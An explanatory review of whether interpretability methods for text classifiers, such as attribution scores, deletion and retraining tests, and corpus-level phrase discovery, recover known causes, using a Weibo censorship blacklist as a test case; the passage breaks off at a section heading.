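# Testing whether interpretability methods for text models recover known causes

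## What does it mean for a phrase to drive an outcome, and why is a known answer needed?

A text classifier assigns a text to a category, such as positive or negative for a film review, toxic or acceptable for a comment, or blocked or allowed for a chat message. Most current classifiers are neural networks trained on labelled examples. They can be highly accurate, but nobody can tell from their parameters why a particular text received its label. Interpretability methods try to explain a prediction by identifying the words, phrases or concepts behind it. People also use these methods to learn about the world. If a classifier accurately predicts which messages a censor blocks, the phrases that drive its predictions may also be the ones that lead the censor to block a message. This inference can be wrong, and usually nobody can check it.

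A chat service might block the message "The candlelight vigil starts at eight." The outcome process is whatever made that decision, which may be a keyword filter, a person or another model. A researcher who cannot inspect this process can still collect allowed and blocked messages and train a classifier to tell them apart. Many interpretability methods then give each word of a single text an attribution score, a number for its importance to the classifier's prediction. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, writes the scores as a list (a₁, …, aₙ), one for each token, meaning a word or a piece of one. In the example, the scores might be 0.7 for "candlelight", 0.2 for "vigil" and almost zero for the rest. A rationale is the set of highest-scored words, offered as the reason for the label. Other methods search the whole collection for corpus-level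 features, which are patterns that recur across many texts. Here that could be a cluster of similar phrases ("candlelight vigil", "evening vigil", "prayer vigil") that appear far more often in blocked messages than in others.

Different attribution methods give very different scores for the same prediction. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021) shows a film review in which one standard method ranks the token "eastwood" highest, two rank it lowest and a fourth puts it in the middle, all for the same classifier built on BERT, a widely used pretrained language network. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey, cites a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of one prediction was below 0.5. Sarpong and Commey think it usually makes little sense to ask which method is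 correct, since each defines importance in its own way. That is a fair point about definitions, but someone who wants to know what gets a message blocked is asking a factual question, and some of those rankings must be misleading about it.

### Causes of the outcome and causes of the prediction

"Which phrases drive the blocking?" can mean either which phrases make the filter block a message or which phrases the classifier uses to predict a block. Both are questions about cause and effect, but they concern different systems. To answer the first, one would edit the message and send it through the filter again. To answer the second, one would rerun the classifier on the edited message.

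Suppose the filter blocks every message that contains "vigil" and no others. The researcher has 1,000 messages, of which 500 were blocked. Of the blocked messages, 495 also contain "candlelight", as do five of the messages that passed, in reference to a candlelight dinner. A classifier that ignores "vigil" and predicts a block whenever "candlelight" appears would miss five blocked messages and raise five false alarms, so it would be right 99% of the time. Deleting "candlelight" from the example message would change the classifier's prediction but not the filter's decision, and deleting "vigil" would change only the filter's decision. A method that ranks "candlelight" first is therefore correct about the classifier but not about the filter. The two words occur together because both belong to one kind of event. The event is a confounder because it influences both whether "candlelight" appears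 and, through "vigil", whether the filter blocks the message.

Bastings and colleagues describe BERT classifiers trained on film reviews that learned largely to ignore the rest of the review when it contained a pattern such as "3 out of 10". The rating predicts the reviewer's opinion very well, but it did not cause that opinion. The problem also occurs outside neural networks. The 2020 paper *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* gives the example of a linear model that explains 94% of the variance in its outcome. Its five coefficients are almost equal in size, though three of the five inputs have no effect on the outcome.

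Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that the right kind of score depends on the application, and contrast credit-risk modelling with biological discovery. Even a score that is "true to the data" need not identify a cause. It takes account of correlations between inputs, so it could give "candlelight" credit because of the words it tends to appear with. *Decomposition of Global Feature Importance into Direct and Associative Components (DEDACT)* (2021) distinguishes the real-world variable from the model's input for a related reason. People who announce a vigil tend to add the word "candlelight", so the decision to announce one can affect the prediction even though the classifier ignores the word "vigil".

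The two answers must be the same if the classifier and the filter respond alike to every possible text, including edited texts that nobody would ever send, because any deletion or insertion then changes both outputs or neither. Accuracy on collected messages is much weaker evidence that the answers are the same. In the example, only ten of the 1,000 messages could distinguish the two words, and none could have if the words had always occurred together.

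*Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (Zhou, Booth and colleagues, 2021) gives a more practical condition. If no classifier can exceed some accuracy p* without using the cause, then one that does exceed p* must be using it, apart from luck on a small test set. In the example, p* is 99%, so the condition is nearly useless. If "candlelight" were equally common in blocked and unblocked messages, and no other word were informative, p* would be 50%, and a classifier with 95% accuracy would have to be using "vigil", though it might also be using something else. *Null importance* (2026) makes the more general point that different notions of relevance can coincide in simple settings but differ when features depend on, duplicate or interact with one another, when there is confounding, or when the model has the wrong form. Most of these conditions usually hold in ordinary language.

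### Faithful and plausible explanations

An explanation is faithful if it reports what the model actually relies on, and plausible if it looks right to people. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) argues for separating the two because a convincing but false account of a model may be the worst outcome, for instance when a judge relies on it to assess a defendant's risk of reoffending. For the classifier that uses "candlelight", the rationale "vigil" is unfaithful, though it may well be plausible and is true of the filter. Faithfulness concerns only the classifier, so a faithful explanation can still name the wrong cause of the outcome.

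*ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019) is the best-known collection of human judgements on this subject. It combines seven datasets, which include film reviews, reports of clinical trials and claims to verify against source texts. For each text, people marked the passages that support the correct label. A method's rationale scores well if it overlaps with those passages. For attribution scores, ERASER uses the area under the precision-recall curve, which reaches 1 when every human-marked word ranks above every other word.

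DeYoung and colleagues describe such agreement as a measure of plausibility. According to *Re-Examining Human Annotations for Interpretable NLP* (2022), annotators for one of the seven datasets had to highlight words that justified the correct answer, with no classifier involved. For another dataset, the rules allowed annotators to highlight words in only one of two sentences when the correct label was "neutral". Marks like these record how a person would defend the label, but a classifier can reach the same label for other reasons. Jacovi and Goldberg add that people cannot judge faithfulness directly, since anyone who understood the model wouldn't need an explanation. Human labels also bias the evaluation towards what the model should have done, which doesn't help when the model is wrong.

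In ERASER's results, the method that agrees better with human marks is not always the one that finds the words with more influence on the classifier. DeYoung and colleagues compared two methods on film reviews, where the classifier was about 97% accurate. One used attention weights, which the network assigns to words as it combines them. The other, LIME, fits a simple linear model to the classifier's outputs on copies of the text with random words missing. Attention agreed better with the human marks (0.417 against 0.280), but deleting the words that LIME ranked highest lowered the classifier's confidence more (by 0.187 on average against 0.129). This is suggestive rather than decisive, because LIME builds its scores by deleting words and a deletion test may favor it. On a dataset of sentence pairs, LIME did better on both measures. Agreement with people and influence on the classifier can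 therefore go together, but one can't be inferred from the other.

### What deletion tests can miss

Deletion tests leave human opinion out. If a word matters to the classifier, removing it should change the prediction. Let m(x) be the classifier's confidence in its original prediction for the text x, and let r be the rationale. ERASER defines two quantities:

- comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x without r), which should be high, because the classifier has lost its evidence;
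- sufficiency = m(x) − m(r alone), which should be low, because the rationale is enough by itself.

If the filter instead blocks any message containing "candlelight" or "vigil", and the researcher's classifier copies this rule exactly, then the outcome and the prediction have the same causes, and the correct answer is both words.

| Words removed from the example | Classifier's confidence in a block |
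|---|---|
| none | 1 |
| "vigil" | 1 |
| "candlelight" | 1 |
| both | 0 |

Removing either word alone changes nothing, so the rationale "vigil" has a comprehensiveness of 1 − 1 = 0, the same as the irrelevant word "eight". If the test removes words one after another, the first of the pair gets no credit and the second gets all of it, although both play the same role in the rule. Zhou and colleagues raise this objection to deletion tests in general. Sufficiency does distinguish "vigil" from "eight", since "vigil" alone still produces a block and "eight" alone does not. But "vigil" by itself gets a perfect sufficiency score, so the score cannot show that "candlelight" is missing from the rationale. Only removing both words at once reveals the pair, and in a long text the tester doesn't know in advance which pair to remove.

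Jacovi and Goldberg trace the difficulty to such tests' assumption that the parts of a text contribute independently. The word "cause" is also ambiguous. *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations* (2020) distinguishes but-for causes from actual causes. Without a but-for cause, the outcome would have been different even if everything else had stayed the same. An actual cause only has to make the difference under some setting of the other features. Both words in the example are actual causes but not but-for causes, because "vigil" would decide the outcome in a message without "candlelight", and vice versa. Deleting single words detects only but-for causes. The Shapley value, which averages a word's contribution over all the orders in which the words could be added, gives each of the two words ½. This is a sensible answer, but it would score poorly on a test that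 deletes one word at a time.

### Unnatural inputs, and two attempts to repair them

Deletion also produces texts unlike anything in the training data. If the classifier's confidence falls, the cause may be the missing word or the strangeness of what remains. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured the second effect in images in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. Their classifier was right on 76.7% of intact pictures, but only 0.5% after they replaced a random 90% of the pixels with a constant value. A new classifier trained on pictures damaged in the same way reached 63.5%, so most of the drop came from unfamiliar inputs rather than lost information.

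Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) give a similar example for language in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*. Suppose we train BERT to classify the sentiment of single words, then explain a prediction by replacing the word with a mask, a special symbol that stands for missing text. Every explanation then depends on the classifier's output for a mask alone. Training on the task never included that input, so the output reflects the network's starting point and random settings rather than anything it learned about sentiment.

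Hooker and colleagues' remedy, ROAR, removes the top-scored features from every training and test example, trains a new model and measures how far accuracy drops. Retraining deals with the unfamiliar inputs, but it does not solve the problem of the two words joined by "or", because a new classifier trained without "vigil" can rely on "candlelight" wherever the two occur together.

Retraining measures how much information about the outcome is left in the texts, so a wrong explanation can score better than a right one. In the earlier example, the filter blocks only "vigil" and the classifier uses only "candlelight", so "candlelight" is the right answer for the classifier. If "candlelight" is deleted from all the messages, a retrained classifier can learn "vigil" and reach 100% accuracy. If "vigil" is deleted instead, the retrained classifier uses "candlelight" and reaches 99%. The test counts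 lower accuracy as the sign of a better explanation, so it favours "vigil", a word the original classifier never used.

Song, Cha and Seo (2023) prove in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* that a transformation that removes all information about the model from an explanation can still improve its ROAR score. They also tested this on three image datasets by smoothing the attribution scores without using the model or the images. One kind of smoothing improved the ROAR score in 74 of 81 comparisons, and another did so in 76. Smoothing helps because it removes whole patches of an image. This may have no close equivalent in text, but the proof does not depend on images.

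Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2021) fixed part of this problem for text in *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP*. If "great" is masked in "The movie is great. I really liked it.", a model can still recognise a positive review from "liked". Their version of ROAR recomputes the attribution scores on each retrained model before masking more words, so it masks "liked" next. Unlike plain ROAR, it recovered the correct order of removal on artificial data in which four of sixteen inputs carry the same information.

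Across eight text datasets and two types of network, no scoring method was consistently best. On one task, integrated gradients did worse than random scores for one network and far better than random for the other. Madsen and colleagues acknowledge two limits of the test. Because every round trains a new model, the results describe a type of model and may not hold for the particular classifier somebody wants explained. Masking can also leak the label. If "bad" is masked only in negative reviews, any "bad" that remains becomes a sign of a positive review.

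Another remedy is to keep the classifier but train it from the start on texts with missing words. Hase and colleagues added to each training batch a copy of its texts with most of the words removed and the labels unchanged, which lowered accuracy by an average of 0.7 percentage points across six datasets. *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) uses a similar method, but masks words instead of removing them. Classifiers trained in the usual way did worse on fully masked texts than always guessing the most common label would, and training with masks eliminated that deficit.

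*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) turns the idea into a general requirement and extends it to the initial training of a language model with eight billion parameters. The paper defines an explanation as faithful only relative to a stated set of interventions, and sets two conditions. *Validity* requires that the model's training covered such interventions, as training with masks covers the removal of a word. *Agreement* requires that the change in the model's output predicted by the scores differ from the observed change by no more than a chosen tolerance ξ.

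This makes the deletion question well posed and shows where the case of "candlelight" or "vigil" goes wrong. Single deletions give both words a score of 0, which correctly predicts the effect of deleting either word alone. If the stated set also includes deleting both words, adding the scores predicts a change of 0, but the observed change is 1. Whether the scores agree with the classifier's behavior therefore depends on which interventions the set includes. However well the scores predict the classifier, they cannot establish what the filter does.

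An independent record of the cause would settle both matters, and researchers can get one in three ways. They can use a keyword filter that records which blacklisted phrase a message matched. They can plant a cue, a word or pattern that determines the label, and confirm from the classifier's accuracy that the classifier relies on it, as Bastings and colleagues do. For concepts that no fixed phrase expresses, they can specify a causal model and use it to generate counterfactual pairs, two versions of a text that differ in one feature and in whatever that feature causes.

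## How do methods extract influential phrases from a whole collection of texts?

To learn whether a phrase influences people, a researcher usually writes two versions of a text, one with the phrase and one without, and shows them to different groups. The researcher must already suspect the phrase, and *Discovery of Treatments from Text Corpora* (Fong and Grimmer, 2016) points out that such experiments are of little help for finding out which features to vary. *Discovering influential text using convolutional neural networks* (Ayers, Sanford and colleagues, 2024) adds that researchers often use subjective judgment to choose the few texts they test, so the chosen features may have no effect, or none outside the experiment.

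Some patterns are also hard to anticipate. In 2013 two US agencies issued an alert about workers who inhaled or touched methylene chloride, a toxic solvent, while refinishing bathtubs. At least 14 workers had died in related circumstances since 2000. A government database already held narrative reports of fatal accidents, but it may have been too large for anyone to notice the pattern. *Conducting sparse feature selection on arbitrarily long phrases in text corpora* (Miratrix and Ackerman, 2015) applies a phrase-selection method to that database. The method's short list of phrases for methylene chloride included "bathtub" and "stripper".

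Attribution scores would give this researcher a separate list of words for each text, and the researcher would then have to combine thousands of lists. Corpus-level methods search for recurring patterns directly. Ayers and colleagues recommend their method mainly for finding candidate phrases to test in later experiments. For instance, if complaints that give dates seem to get answered faster, a researcher can write two complaints that differ only in whether they give dates.

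### A convolutional network that searches for phrases

The method of Ayers and colleagues trains a classifier whose parts correspond to groups of similar phrases. It processes a text in four steps:

1. A small pretrained BERT model turns each token into a vector, a list of 288 numbers in the version for Chinese. The vector depends on the surrounding words, so "vigil" has a different one in "candlelight vigil" than in "a nurse's vigil". Ayers and colleagues leave BERT unchanged and train only the later steps.
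2. A filter slides over the text and computes an activation for every window of K neighbouring tokens. The activation is a = σ(W·p + b), where p contains the vectors in the window, W and b are the filter's learned weights and constant, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) converts any number to a value between 0 and 1.
3. For each filter, the network keeps only the highest activation in the text. This step is called max-pooling.
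4. The network multiplies each of these values by an output weight, adds them up with a constant, and applies σ again to get the predicted probability of the outcome.

Suppose K is 3 and each word of "The candlelight vigil starts at eight" is one token. The message then has four windows, and a filter might give them activations of 0.7, 0.9, 0.4 and 0.1. The network keeps only the highest, 0.9, which comes from "candlelight vigil starts". Suppose also that this filter has an output weight of 3, a second filter has an activation of 0.2 and a weight of −1, and the constant is −1. The sum is 3 × 0.9 − 1 × 0.2 − 1 = 1.5, so the predicted probability that the message is blocked is σ(1.5), or about 82%.

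Filters are learned during training rather than specified by hand. A filter can affect the prediction only through the window in each text where it responds most strongly, so training favours filters that respond strongly to phrases that distinguish one outcome from the other.

Ayers and colleagues used the method on two datasets. One contains 28,386 posts about COVID from Weibo, a Chinese social media platform, and the outcome is whether a commercial blacklist flags the post. The other contains complaints to the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, and the outcome is whether the company responded in time. The Weibo network has eight filters with windows of five characters and eight with windows of seven. It has 27,681 trainable parameters, compared with 12.3 million in the BERT model that supplies the vectors.

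### What the loss function penalises

Training minimises a loss with four terms:

L = E + λ₁ Σ W² + λ₂ max(R) + λ₃ Σ |w|

- E = −(1/N) Σ [Y log Ŷ + (1 − Y) log(1 − Ŷ)] is the prediction error over N texts, where Y is the true outcome (0 or 1) and Ŷ the predicted probability.
- Σ W² is the sum of the squared filter weights. Penalising it (an L2 penalty) keeps the weights small, which makes it harder for a filter to fit the quirks of a few texts.
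- max(R) is the largest positive correlation between the activations of any two filters, measured over all windows of all texts.
- Σ |w| is the sum of the absolute output weights. This L1 penalty pushes the weights of unhelpful filters towards zero.

The λs set the strength of each penalty. The correlation penalty, which is the unusual one, discourages duplicate filters, which the other terms do little to prevent. If two identical copies with output weights of 1.5 each replaced a filter for "vigil" with a weight of 3, the predictions would be exactly the same, and so would the L1 penalty, since 1.5 + 1.5 = 3. The L2 penalty does count the second copy's weights, but Ayers and colleagues set its strength to only 0.001 for the Weibo network and to zero for the complaints. Identical copies have a correlation of 1, so at the strength of 3 used for Weibo, the correlation penalty adds 3 to the loss.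 By comparison, guessing 50% for every text gives a prediction error of only 0.69.

Some duplicate filters remain despite the penalty. Ayers and colleagues match four of the 16 Weibo filters to the blacklisted phrase "Wuhan virus", and three more respond to variants of "profiting from national disasters". This may be partly because the penalty compares only filters with the same window length, so a five-character filter can duplicate a seven-character one without being penalized. But that can't be the whole explanation, because with only two possible lengths, at least two of any three filters must have the same length and be compared. Filters might also share their top phrases but differ on most other windows, which would keep their correlation low.

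The penalty could also discourage a correct answer. If a blacklist had separate entries for "candlelight" and "vigil", filters for the two words would often activate on the same windows, so the penalty would favour merging the filters or dropping one.

Ayers and colleagues tried 486 combinations of settings for the Weibo data and chose among them based on accuracy, how strongly the filters were correlated, and how many filters were "useful". They acknowledge that considering more than accuracy makes the choice more subjective. They discarded a filter if its highest activation varied by less than 0.05 from text to text, which removed four of the 16 filters on each dataset.

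### How a filter gets its name

To interpret a trained filter, which is only a block of numbers, Ayers and colleagues list the windows in held-out texts that activate it most, check the sign of its output weight and read the texts around those windows. A person then writes a label for the filter. Labeling can be easy, as with one Weibo filter whose only distinct top phrase is "Jiang Chaoliang is in Wuhan", which names a provincial party secretary.

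Other labels fit only some of the phrases. The top phrases of the filter labelled "party secretary" include two about provincial secretaries, but also two about a virology institute. Ayers and colleagues label one complaints filter "use of contractions". It responds most to fragments such as "'ve asked multiple times", "'m committing fraud and" and "'t able to receive". A label describing customers' frustration at getting nowhere would also fit most of these fragments, and the complaints have no list of true causes to check either label against.

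A label can fit every top phrase and still misdescribe the rule. All the top phrases of the Weibo filter with the largest output weight contain the name of the Wuhan Institute of Virology. A reader without the blacklist would probably name the filter after the institute, and posts naming it do get flagged. But the blacklist entry is "Wuhan virus", whose Chinese characters are also the first four characters of the institute's short name. The entry therefore also catches posts that have nothing to do with the institute. Ayers and colleagues had the blacklist and could match the filter to the correct entry.

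BERT's vectors create a further difficulty because they carry information from outside the window. The top phrases for two filters mention only "the Institute of Virology", and Ayers and colleagues use the rest of the posts to link one of these filters to "Wuhan virus". They acknowledge that nobody can confirm that the vectors encode the same context a human reader supplies.

A short list of top phrases can also misrepresent the filter. Jacovi, Sar Shalom and Goldberg (2018), in *Understanding Convolutional Neural Networks for Text Classification*, studied simpler networks of this type on product, film and business reviews. Max-pooling always returns some window, even if nothing in the text matches the filter well, so Jacovi and colleagues estimated a threshold for each filter and ignored weaker activations. On film reviews, this removed about 44% of the pooled values, and accuracy rose slightly.

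The phrases above the threshold were not always similar. For one filter, 83% of them resembled "was super intriguing" and the other 17% began with words like "go wrong", which in these reviews usually follows "can't". Filters also responded to the absence of words. One gave "is extremely useful" a score of 9.5 but "is not useful" only 2.86, because "not" contributed −3.4. A list of the filter's top phrases would not show this effect.

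Jacovi and colleagues suggest grouping the phrases above the threshold by which of their words contribute most to the score, then listing each group's top phrases alongside near-identical phrases with low scores. In their networks, a word has the same vector in every context, so a phrase's score is the sum of separate contributions from its words. With BERT's vectors, each contribution also depends on the neighbouring words, which makes the groups harder to interpret.

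A more recent approach names the features first. In *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models*, Arnaudo, Bennouna and Martin (2026) ask a language model to describe how pairs of texts differ and to merge similar descriptions into features. They then fit a statistical model to score each text on those features.

### A topic-like model that uses the response

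Fong and Grimmer look for broader features, such as a candidate's legal career. They rejected two existing tools. Ordinary topic models describe a text by the share of it that belongs to each topic. The shares add up to 1, so if readers prefer a text with more about military service, nobody can tell whether they like the military content or dislike whatever it displaced. Regression on single words avoids this, but the presence of one word is hard to interpret.

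Their model, the supervised Indian Buffet Process, gives each text i a row Zᵢ of zeros and ones that records which features it has. A text can have any combination of them. The model then assumes that the same features generate both the words and the response:

- Xᵢ ~ Normal(ZᵢA, σ²), where Xᵢ is the text's word data and each row of A is one feature's typical pattern of words;
- Yᵢ ~ Normal(Zᵢβ, 1/τ), where Yᵢ is the reader's response, β contains the effect of each feature, and τ sets how little responses vary around the prediction.

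A biography with the features "lawyer" and "veteran" should therefore contain the sum of the two word patterns, and the response to it should reflect the sum of the two effects. The fitting procedure re-estimates the patterns, the effects and the zeros and ones in turn until they stop changing much. A text is more likely to be assigned a feature that helps explain its words or the response to it, so the response influences the discovered features. For new texts, Fong and Grimmer infer the features without using the response. Otherwise, as *How to Make Causal Inferences Using Texts* (2018) explains, the inferred features would depend on the response whose causes the researcher wants to estimate.

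Fong and Grimmer tested the model on 1,246 biographies of congressional candidates, which 1,886 survey participants rated from 0 to 100. They asked for ten features and read the ten words with the largest values in each feature's pattern. One list is easy to name because it includes "law school", "juris" and "law firm", but another is harder because it combines "governor", "worked", "older" and "grandfather". They also use judgement to choose which version of the model to report. They fit it many times, shortlist versions by how well the top words of each feature go together, and then choose the one with the most "substantively clear" features. Clear features are easier to study, but their clarity isn't evidence that they caused the ratings. Saenger, Hinck and colleagues later developed another topic model for the same purpose in *AutoPersuade* (2024) and used it on arguments for veganism.

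### Regression on word sequences

A simpler method doesn't require naming hidden features. It counts how often each word sequence (n-gram) occurs in each text and fits a regression that predicts the outcome from the counts. There can be far more sequences than texts, so the loss includes an L1 penalty λ Σ |βⱼ| on the coefficients. A sequence's coefficient is exactly zero if making it slightly nonzero would reduce the prediction error by less than it would increase the penalty. The method selects the sequences with nonzero coefficients as the influential phrases.

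Jia, Miratrix and colleagues (2014), in *Concise comparative summaries (CCS) of large text corpora with a human experiment*, used such regressions to find what distinguishes newspaper articles about one country from the rest. They set λ to produce a list short enough for people to read, typically 15 phrases, rather than to get the best predictions. They did not believe that only those few phrases were relevant. When Ayers and colleagues compared this method with their own, they similarly allowed at most 16 three-word sequences. The length of such a list therefore does not indicate how many causes there are.

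Counts of common phrases vary more than those of rare ones, so common phrases can influence the prediction with smaller coefficients and incur a smaller penalty. Without a correction, words like "the" get onto the list of influential phrases by chance. Jia and colleagues correct for this by dividing each phrase's counts by the square root of the sum of their squares, which puts common and rare phrases on the same scale.

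The regression also tends to avoid phrases that are highly correlated with those already selected. This keeps the list short, but when two phrases nearly always occur together, a few texts may determine which one the regression selects. Some selected phrases still need interpretation. For Mexico, Jia and colleagues' list included "president felipe", a fragment that refers to President Felipe Calderón.

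Counting every possible long phrase soon becomes impractical. Miratrix and Ackerman extend the method to phrases of any length, including phrases with gaps that any word can fill. Their algorithm starts with single words and gradually lengthens them. At each step it calculates a limit on how much any longer version of a phrase could improve the fit, and skips those versions if the limit is below the improvement from the best phrase found so far.

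Feldman, Venugopal and colleagues (2026) apply the L1 penalty to a newer kind of feature in *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments*. Their features come from a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents a language model's internal activations as a few active features out of many. They warn that the coefficients are biased and sensitive to the number of features, and they still choose the final features by hand.

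### Word lists adjusted for confounders

None of these methods corrects for a confounder that affects both the wording and the outcome. Suppose 80% of mortgage complaints get a timely response, but only 40% of credit card complaints do. If "escrow" appears in every mortgage complaint and no credit card complaint, it predicts the outcome well, but adding it to a credit card complaint might not make a timely response more likely.

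Pryzant, Shen and colleagues (2018), in *Deconfounded Lexicon Induction for Interpretable Social Science*, look for a list of words L that predicts the outcome Y beyond what the recorded confounders C already predict. They define the best list of a given size as the one that maximises

I(L) = E[Var(E[Y | L(T), C] | C)],

where L(T) stands for the listed words that occur in the text T. With C held fixed, the inner part measures how much the expected outcome varies with those words, and the outer E averages this over the values of C. I(L) is also the amount by which the words reduce the squared error of the best possible prediction from C alone. Longer lists can only raise it, and the whole vocabulary would trivially score best, so it can compare only lists of equal size.

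In the example, "escrow" never varies among complaints about the same product, so its I(L) is 0. Suppose "ma'am" appears in half the complaints about each product and raises the response rate from 70% to 90% for mortgages and from 30% to 50% for cards. The expected outcome is then 0.1 above or below its product average, so I(L) = 0.1² = 0.01. If we ignored the product, the variance explained by "escrow" would be 0.2² = 0.04, four times as much as for "ma'am".

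Trying every possible list is impractical, so Pryzant and colleagues train neural networks and extract word scores from them. One network first predicts the outcome from the confounders, then uses the text to improve that prediction. Another learns a summary of the text that helps predict the outcome but not the confounders. Pryzant and colleagues then rank words by their average attention weight or by the size of the network's weights on them. These rankings are rules of thumb and don't maximise I(L) directly, though the paper uses the drop in prediction error to choose settings and compare methods.

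One test used 189,486 financial complaints, with the product and the type of issue as confounders. Ordinary regression favoured words such as "wells", "fargo" and "hipaa", which reflect the company or the subject. The top words from one of the new networks included "ma'am", "honor" and "submitted".

The adjustment covers only recorded confounders, and it can also remove a true cause. In the example of the filter that blocks "vigil", suppose the researcher records whether each message announces a vigil, and the messages that do are exactly those containing the word. The record alone then predicts every block, so no word can improve the prediction, and I(L) is 0 even for "vigil". The method needs texts that share the same value of the confounder but differ in whether they contain the word.

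*Interpretable Neural Architectures for Attributing an Ad's Performance to its Writing Style* (Pryzant, Sone and Basu, 2018) extends the approach from words to phrases of up to four words. It uses a convolutional network much like that of Ayers and colleagues, but trains it to be uninformative about an advertisement's brand. The network averages each filter's activations over the text instead of keeping the highest, so a single strong phrase counts for less in a longer text.

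### What each method can represent

A method cannot recover a cause that its output has no way to express.

| Method | What it reports | Interchangeable phrasings | Two distant words that matter only together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network (Ayers and colleagues) | Groups of similar short phrases | One filter can cover them | Usually two separate filters |
| Topic-like model (Fong and Grimmer) | Sets of words that mark a theme | Together, but mixed with related words | Perhaps in one theme, but not as a condition |
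| L1 regression on word sequences | Exact sequences | A separate entry for each | Separate entries, unless a phrase with a gap spans them |
| Adjusted word lists (Pryzant and colleagues) | Single words | A separate entry for each word | Both words, with no link between them |

The main argument for the convolutional network is that it can group interchangeable phrasings. If people write "candlelight vigil", "evening vigil" and "prayer vigil", regression must find each phrase separately, and each may be too rare to be selected. The three have similar vectors, so one network filter can respond to all of them. Ayers and colleagues expect their method to do best when the cause is a concept that people can express in many ways. This flexibility is a drawback if a keyword blacklist determines the outcome, because a network filter for "vigil" may also respond to "memorial service", which is not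 on the blacklist. Regression can represent a blacklisted phrase exactly if it counts word sequences of the same length. If it counts only three-word sequences, a two-word phrase can appear only as part of longer ones.

All four methods have difficulty with combinations of distant words. One entry on the Weibo blacklist requires both "inaction" and "local government", which may be far apart in a post. The convolutional network could assign a filter to each term, with output weights of 4 and a constant of −6. The predicted probability of a block would then be σ(2), or 88%, when both filters are fully active, and σ(−2), or 12%, when only one is. These predictions would be roughly right, but a person who named the filters one at a time would report two separate causes, even though neither term triggers this entry by itself.

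## Do these methods recover the phrases on a known censorship list?

When a keyword blacklist determines which posts are censored, a researcher can check a method's answer against the list. Ayers and colleagues ran their convolutional network, an L1 regression on three-word sequences and the topic-like model of Fong and Grimmer on Weibo posts about COVID, then compared the results with the blacklist entries that the posts had triggered. The network found five of the common entries and the regression found three. The topic-like model didn't clearly find any.

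### What the labels establish

The posts come from *Weibo-COV*, a public collection by Hu, Huang and colleagues (2020). They identified 20 million active Weibo users and gathered the almost 693 million posts on those users' home pages from December 2019 to April 2020. They kept the 40.9 million that matched at least one of 179 search terms related to the epidemic. Ayers and colleagues used 28,386 of these posts, all from February 2020.

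Ayers and colleagues labeled the posts with a content-review service from Baidu, the Chinese search company. The service estimates the probability that a text is objectionable. It returns exactly 1 only when the text matches an entry on a blacklist, and it then names the entry. They therefore had an outcome for each post and, for every flagged post, the phrase responsible. That phrase is a but-for cause of the flag if the post matches only one entry, but if the post matches two, neither is, as with the earlier filter for "candlelight" or "vigil".

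The labels come from Baidu's blacklist, so they do not show how Weibo's own censors decide. ChinaFile's *Service-Level Censorship* describes how China leaves most censorship inside the country to the companies that run the platforms, so one company's blacklist need not match another's practice. Hu and colleagues collected the posts from users' home pages, where posts that Weibo had already deleted or hidden would not have appeared. Every post that Baidu's blacklist flagged was therefore still public on Weibo when they collected it.

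Weibo also uses human reviewers, as a former Weibo censor describes in Radio Free Asia's *Former Chinese Censor Calls on Social Media Users to Stand Up*. Software deletes posts that contain certain banned words and sends others, such as posts that mention the government, to the reviewers. A reviewer can let a post through, keep it out of search results, block reposts, or make it visible only to its writer.

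Research on censors' decisions also finds that keywords alone don't determine which posts are removed. *Linguistic Fingerprints of Internet Censorship* (2020) uses Weibo posts that all contain sensitive keywords, but censors removed only some of them. The randomized experiments in *Reverse-Engineering Censorship in China* support the view that censors let people criticise the state and its leaders but remove posts about events that could lead to collective action. In *AI-tocracy*, Cao, Li and Yue (2025) studied an automated system sold by a leading Chinese internet company and found that its decisions differed notably from those of human censors.

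The Weibo data are still just as good a test of interpretability methods, because the test only needs outcomes produced by a known rule, and Baidu's blacklist provides one. But the phrases a method recovers from these data are evidence about Baidu's list, not about what Weibo suppressed in February 2020. The labels also reflect the list as it stood when Ayers and colleagues used the service. Because blacklists change, that list may differ from the one in force when people wrote the posts.

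### Five entries out of ten

Recovery is the degree to which a method's output contains the known causes and little else. Ayers and colleagues list the ten blacklist entries that matched most often and the percentage frequency of each. Recovery for the network can therefore be calculated both by counting every entry equally and by giving common entries more weight.

| | Number of entries | Combined frequency (percentage points) | Average per entry |
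|---|---|---|---|
| Found by the network | 5 | 35.7 | 7.1 |
| Missed | 5 | 15.1 | 3.0 |
| All ten | 10 | 50.8 | 5.1 |

By count, recovery is 5/10, or 50%. By frequency, it is 35.7/50.8, or about 70%. The second figure is higher because the network tended to find the common entries. On average, an entry that it found was more than twice as frequent as one that it missed. (If some posts match several entries, adding the frequencies counts those posts more than once, so the 70% is approximate.)

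The 70% figure is more useful for explaining why most flagged posts were flagged, and the 50% figure for learning what a censor forbids. Even the 50% may be too high, because the ten entries are only the most common ones. A rare entry can be the most revealing one on a blacklist, but learning it barely improves a classifier's accuracy. If an entry accounts for 3% of flagged posts and half of all posts are flagged, ignoring it lowers accuracy by at most 1.5 percentage points.

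Ayers and colleagues kept 12 filters, enough to cover all ten entries, but seven of them matched just two entries, "Wuhan virus" and "profiting from national disasters". That left five filters for the other eight entries, of which the network found three. A researcher who did not know the list would have seen 12 apparent findings and might have reported many more causes than the five that the network found.

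The choice of posts probably helped too. The 179 search terms that Hu and colleagues used include the short name of the Wuhan Institute of Virology, which contains the entry "Wuhan virus". They also include the name of Jiang Chaoliang, which is also among the entries that the network found. Mentioning either name was enough for an active user's post to be collected. Both entries would be rarer in a random sample of Weibo posts, and so harder to find.

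### What an accuracy of 87% implies

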